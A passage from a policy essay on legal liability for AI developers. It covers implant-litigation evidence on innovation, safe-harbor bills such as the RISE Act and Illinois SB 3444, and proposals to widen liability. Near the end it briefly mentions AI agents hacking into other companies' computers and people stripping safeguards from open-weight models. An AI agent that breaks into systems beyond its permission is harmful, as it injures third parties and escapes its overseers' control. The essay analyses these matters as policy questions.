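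The first calculation fits a small model that adds little to what is already public, and the second fits one with new and poorly understood abilities. Liability ought to discourage only the second, dangerous release, but it could do more to discourage the first, useful one. A developer worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so it would count only $1 million of the $200 million in expected harm from the second release, but all of the $5 million in ordinary damages from the first.

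### Jaw implants and other evidence

Something close to the open-weight example happened in medicine. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. A company that sells a general-purpose material usually isn't liable for what a buyer makes from it, and DuPont won every case that went to trial. But the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, when it had earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market.

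*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured how lawsuits over jaw and breast implants affected patenting of other implants. It compared patents for those other implants with patents for non-implant medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, the implant patents fell by 36% relative to the non-implant patents. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

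An open-weight developer is in a similar position to DuPont. It earns little from each use of its model, and if a small company that builds on the model goes bankrupt, the developer may be the only defendant worth suing. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. It could be worse for AI, since DuPont could turn away implant makers and keep supplying everybody else, whereas a developer can't control who downloads published weights. However, DuPont had said its plastic was not made for medical use. The case for making a developer pay is stronger when its model itself supplies the dangerous instructions. The comparison is also weak for a developer that earns billions from selling access.

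In manufacturing overall, liability seems to have encouraged research up to a point. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s. Liability at its average cost was associated with 15% higher research spending relative to sales, but very high liability costs were associated with lower spending. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. He also thinks courts are harder on novel products, which would put AI developers at a disadvantage. So few AI cases have reached a verdict that it is hard to say whether developers' liability costs are moderate or very high by this standard.

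Studies of states that limited lawsuits have had mixed results. Viscusi cites an analysis by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that credited such reforms with preventing 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades, which challenges the view that lawsuits make people safer. But Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, which is evidence against the claim that lawsuits stifle innovation.

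*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides the closest evidence on companies sued over their own products. It follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major set of lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of the same type. Their rivals slowed down too, but by less. The lawsuits didn't reduce patenting or applications for other types of device, and the slowdown ended soon after the litigation did. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer.

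Seven years is a long time in AI, so a similar slowdown would hurt users more. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies may delay partly because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. That worry doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI or Character.AI, which announced new protections on the same days that families sued them. Unlike device makers, they also didn't need a regulator's approval first.

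### What has happened since 2023

Most of what Perault feared has not happened so far. Developers have put models into more products, including the search summaries, advertising tools and shopping assistant that have led to lawsuits. New companies have kept entering the market, among them Mistral and xAI, both founded in 2023.

Open-weight releases continued as well. Meta published Llama 2 five months after Perault's article. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. Many of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. American plaintiffs would have trouble collecting damages from these companies. If liability did discourage American developers from publishing weights, users might switch to Chinese models, leaving victims no better off.

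This is only a partial test, because the law stayed unsettled throughout. Companies may have expected to win their cases, or to get immunity from Congress if they lost. A court ruling that made them pay large damages could still change their plans. Researchers also can't count the products that companies decided not to build, a gap that Perault had asked them to fill. But developers kept releasing products even though they could see that their immunity was doubtful and that lawsuits were multiplying, so legal risk at its present level evidently doesn't stop them.

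A few large companies dominate the most advanced models, as Perault and Goldman feared, but the price of computing power is enough to explain that. OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion by the time of Goldman's lecture. Companies also have reasons besides liability to withhold model weights. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

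## Safe harbors and other proposals to set the terms of liability

Under ordinary tort law, a developer learns whether it took enough care only when a court decides, which may be years after it released the model. With a safe harbor, the developer can know in advance. The legislature sets a standard, such as running certain tests or publishing certain documents, and a developer that meets it is protected from some claims, even if its model later hurts somebody.

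In the earlier example, the developer skipped a $9 million safeguard because victims recovered only 40% of their losses. Now suppose a statute protects any developer that installs the safeguard from liability. The developer buys it, because spending $9 million avoids all of the $10 million it expected to pay in damages. The expected harm falls from $25 million to $5 million.

Once protected, the developer has no financial incentive to take further precautions. Suppose another measure costing $0.5 million would halve the remaining $5 million of expected harm. A developer that still had to pay 40% of the harm would save $1 million in liability by adding it, but the protected developer saves nothing, so it skips the measure. A standard that required both precautions would solve this, since $9.5 million is still less than $10 million, but whoever wrote the standard would have to know about the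 cheaper one.

The bargain also works only if victims would otherwise recover between 36% and 45% of their losses. Below 36%, the developer would expect to pay less than $9 million and would turn the offer down. Above 45%, it would buy the safeguard anyway, and the safe harbor would only make it skip the further measure. Protection may also save legal fees, which would make the offer more attractive. But a legislature can't tell whether a safe harbor will help without some idea of what developers would otherwise pay.

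### Three offers of protection

Perault considered two small changes to Section 230 before settling on a separate law. Congress could delete the words "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, or specify that a language model answering a prompt doesn't count as one. He thought deleting the words would give all online platforms broader protection than most policymakers wanted, and excluding language models would leave developers with too little reason to prevent illegal output.

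His own plan was a narrow two-year immunity. During that time, committees of technologists, academics and community organizations would study the models, for example to see whether they censored some political views more than others. The committees might then recommend a permanent policy. The plan is closer to an experiment than to a safe harbor, because developers would not have to meet a safety standard. If Congress had passed it immediately, the two years would have included Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024. His mother might have had no claim, and the committees would have had few court cases to learn from.

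Legislators have since written two bills that do set conditions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which concerns AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, which concerns disasters. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills.

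| | Perault's plan | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Generated text, except in cases such as active involvement in federal crimes | AI errors that occur while a licensed professional is serving a client | Harm to 100 or more people, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting alone |
| Condition | No safety standard | Publish technical documents and known limitations, and keep them current | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of test results |
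| Who checks | Government-funded committees study the effects | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance, unless the developer chooses federal evaluation |
| When it ends | After two years | No end date | When overlapping federal rules arrive |

Suppose an AI tool recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a doctor prescribes it. Under the RISE Act, the injured patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the act's conditions. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Lummis denies that this is blanket immunity and says professionals must verify the AI's output. That is reasonable for a drug dose, which a doctor can look up, but less so for a tool that finds patterns no doctor can see in a scan.

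The disclosure rules are fairly demanding. A developer would have to publish its hidden instructions to the model, any written principles it used in training, and its guidance to the people who rated the model's answers. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give written reasons. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. But because the rules cover only disclosure, a developer could honestly report that it had tested very little and still qualify, unless a court found that reckless.

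The Illinois bill requires less of developers. Each developer writes its own protocol, which must describe tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. The developer must have followed the protocol before release, but the wording doesn't require it to continue afterwards. A developer that has already produced a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the models don't pass.

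Complying with another state's similar law also counts. Since California and New York already require the largest developers to adopt safety frameworks, some companies might gain immunity in Illinois without doing anything new. In the example, the legislature would be giving away $10 million of protection and getting no safeguard in return.

Neither bill would clearly spare a developer the cost of a trial. The RISE Act makes developers "immune from civil liability," and the Illinois bill provides that they "shall not be held liable," but the Ninth Circuit held in the Meta case that similar words in Section 230 create only a defense to liability. Both bills also make an exception for recklessness, and a plaintiff who plausibly alleges recklessness can demand the company's records to prove it. A small developer that mainly fears legal fees would therefore get less protection from the RISE Act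 than its title suggests.

Neither bill has become law. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, listed Lummis's bill as still in committee in mid-2026. The Illinois Senate sent Cunningham's bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day the bill's last deadline expired, according to the legislature's record, *SB3444* (2026).

### Proposals that would make developers easier to sue

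Of the main proposals to widen liability, only the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed immunity and done nothing else. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2023. According to the official summary, GovInfo's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*, it would have ended Section 230 protection when the conduct at issue involved using or providing generative AI.

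*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, the sponsors' announcement, promised that their bill would empower people harmed by generative AI to sue. But they would still have had to win an ordinary case. The bill would have mattered most in borderline cases, such as an accurate summary of somebody else's libel. Its wording was so broad that a website might also have lost Section 230 protection if it used generative AI to moderate users' posts.

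In late 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several industry groups opposed it as a threat to free expression, content moderation and innovation. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act* (2023).

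Hawley's next bill, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025, went further. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. The official section-by-section summary mentions no change to Section 230, so a company might still try to raise it as a defense.

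The AI LEAD Act would also let victims sue the deployer when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. If an American startup built a product on a Chinese open-weight model, for example, the startup might have to pay for the model's defects. That would help victims and give startups a reason to test the models they use, but many could not afford the tests or the damages.

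A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee stresses that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps. Courts would decide after the fact whether a design was defective. Lawmakers would therefore not have to write a standard in advance, but developers would get none of the certainty that a safe harbor offers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposes to remove immunity and create new liability. Her nearly 300-page discussion draft of March 2026 would allow negligence and strict liability claims for injuries, financial losses, damaged reputations and psychological harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable," the plaintiff would not have to show that a better one existed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would also repeal Section 230 completely after two years. Even forums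 that don't use AI would then lose their protection, which seems a drastic way to settle a question about chatbots. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it two days after its release.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has written two model bills. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes one that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill counts 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, and it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Illinois bill uses nearly the same figures but would protect developers in many of the disasters for which the institute's bill would make them pay regardless of fault.

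Under the institute's rule, the developer of an open-weight model would be strictly liable for five years after release for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by the model or its derivatives, no matter who deployed them. Since people routinely strip safeguards from published models, a court would probably find misuse of a stripped model foreseeable. The size threshold would exempt most small models, including many whose release does more good than harm. The time limit is harder to justify on safety grounds because copies of the model will still exist after five years, although better models may have made them less important by then.

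The institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller disasters and individual injuries. It would treat an advanced model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else's modification caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen the modification. This defense would not apply if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable the modification. The bill sets no five-year limit for open weights, and it can cover a model because of its capabilities, even if training it took little computing power. Developers of small open-weight models therefore face a greater risk of liability under this bill than under the one about catastrophes.

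It also addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that companies may avoid safety tests because the results could help plaintiffs. Developers would have to keep test results and other safety records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them, so avoiding tests would be a poor legal strategy.

Two proposals from the fall of 2026 concern AI agents. The federal hacking statute requires intent, so it is a poor fit for break-ins by these agents. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not turn to that statute in its current form. The attorney Elimu Kajunju replies that companies can't claim ignorance after several such incidents.

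Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the statute. They had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Any company selling a strong coding agent already knows that it can hack, so most cases would depend on the safeguards. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, an unusually low bar for a crime, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

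Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm. Developers have the least commercial reason to protect these victims.

### Objections to safe harbors

A standard can be out of date soon after a legislature adopts it. A sensible safety standard for chatbots in 2023 would probably have covered false statements and advice about weapons, but not agents that break into other companies' computers. A developer could have met that standard while doing nothing about such agents. Perault's two-year limit is one response. The RISE Act instead requires each developer to describe its model at least as rigorously as its peers do, so the standard can rise without a new law. It can also fall if the whole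 industry becomes careless. Defenders of safe harbors can fairly reply that courts are slow too, and that developers still have very few AI verdicts to learn from.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Suppose the statute in the example asked for a $100,000 report in place of the safeguard. The developer would write the report and skip the safeguard. The expected harm would stay at $25 million and victims would lose the $10 million they would otherwise have recovered, a worse result than having no safe harbor. The exception for recklessness in both bills would deny protection to a company that knowingly used its paperwork to hide a grave danger, but a merely careless company would keep its protection.

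Disclosure is still useful because researchers and customers can compare published test results, and a company is more willing to publish them in exchange for protection from liability. This is probably the best argument for a safe harbor over making developers easier to sue, though it holds only if the law specifies which tests to run.

Companies also have a strong interest in a standard that is easy to meet. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill under which it would write its own protocol, and the RISE Act measures each company partly against the rest of the industry. Developers understand the technology better than legislators do, which is the usual defense of giving them this influence. That is a reason to consult them, but an independent body could still set the minimum. The Illinois bill's European option comes closest to this, because the developer has to accept requirements that it can't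 rewrite alone.

The objection that victims go unpaid is partly right. In the original example, victims expected to lose $25 million and recover $10 million, leaving them $15 million short. With the safe harbor they recover nothing but expect to lose only $5 million, so they are better off as a group. That doesn't help the people the model does injure. Under the RISE Act, those people can still sue the professional. Under the Illinois bill, they might have no one to sue except a terrorist. The Price-Anderson Act at least required insurance along with its cap, whereas the Illinois bill sets the cap at zero and requires no insurance.

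A legislature could also let compliance count in a developer's favor without deciding the case. The institute's product liability bill provides that meeting a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability." The developer would then still have some reason to add the $0.5 million measure, but it might not buy the $9 million safeguard, because it could no longer be sure of escaping the $10 million. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for more research on combining approaches to liability.

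### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did two years earlier, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Durbin and Lummis are retiring, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will need new lead sponsors.

The new Congress will also have to decide how much state law to override. That decision could matter more to injured people than any change to Section 230, because the suits over chatbot deaths rely mainly on state tort law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Congress could override state AI statutes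 without affecting ordinary tort claims. Blackburn's draft expressly preserves those claims, and the AI LEAD Act would let states give victims stronger protection. The RISE Act, by contrast, would block state claims against any developer that qualified for its immunity.

Trahan has also joined Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. An announcement on Capitol Releases says they narrowed the bill's override of state law after seven weeks of consultation. The Fulcrum describes a contrasting federal framework, under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools. Such a law could end suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting, regardless of the evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

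President Trump has favored voluntary commitments. On September 29 the White House announced that AI executives had signed one, which Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). At Hawley's hearing the next day, the Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, while most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a new liability law will probably need Republican votes. Hawley has sponsored three of these proposals, but Roll Call describes his position as at odds with much of his party.
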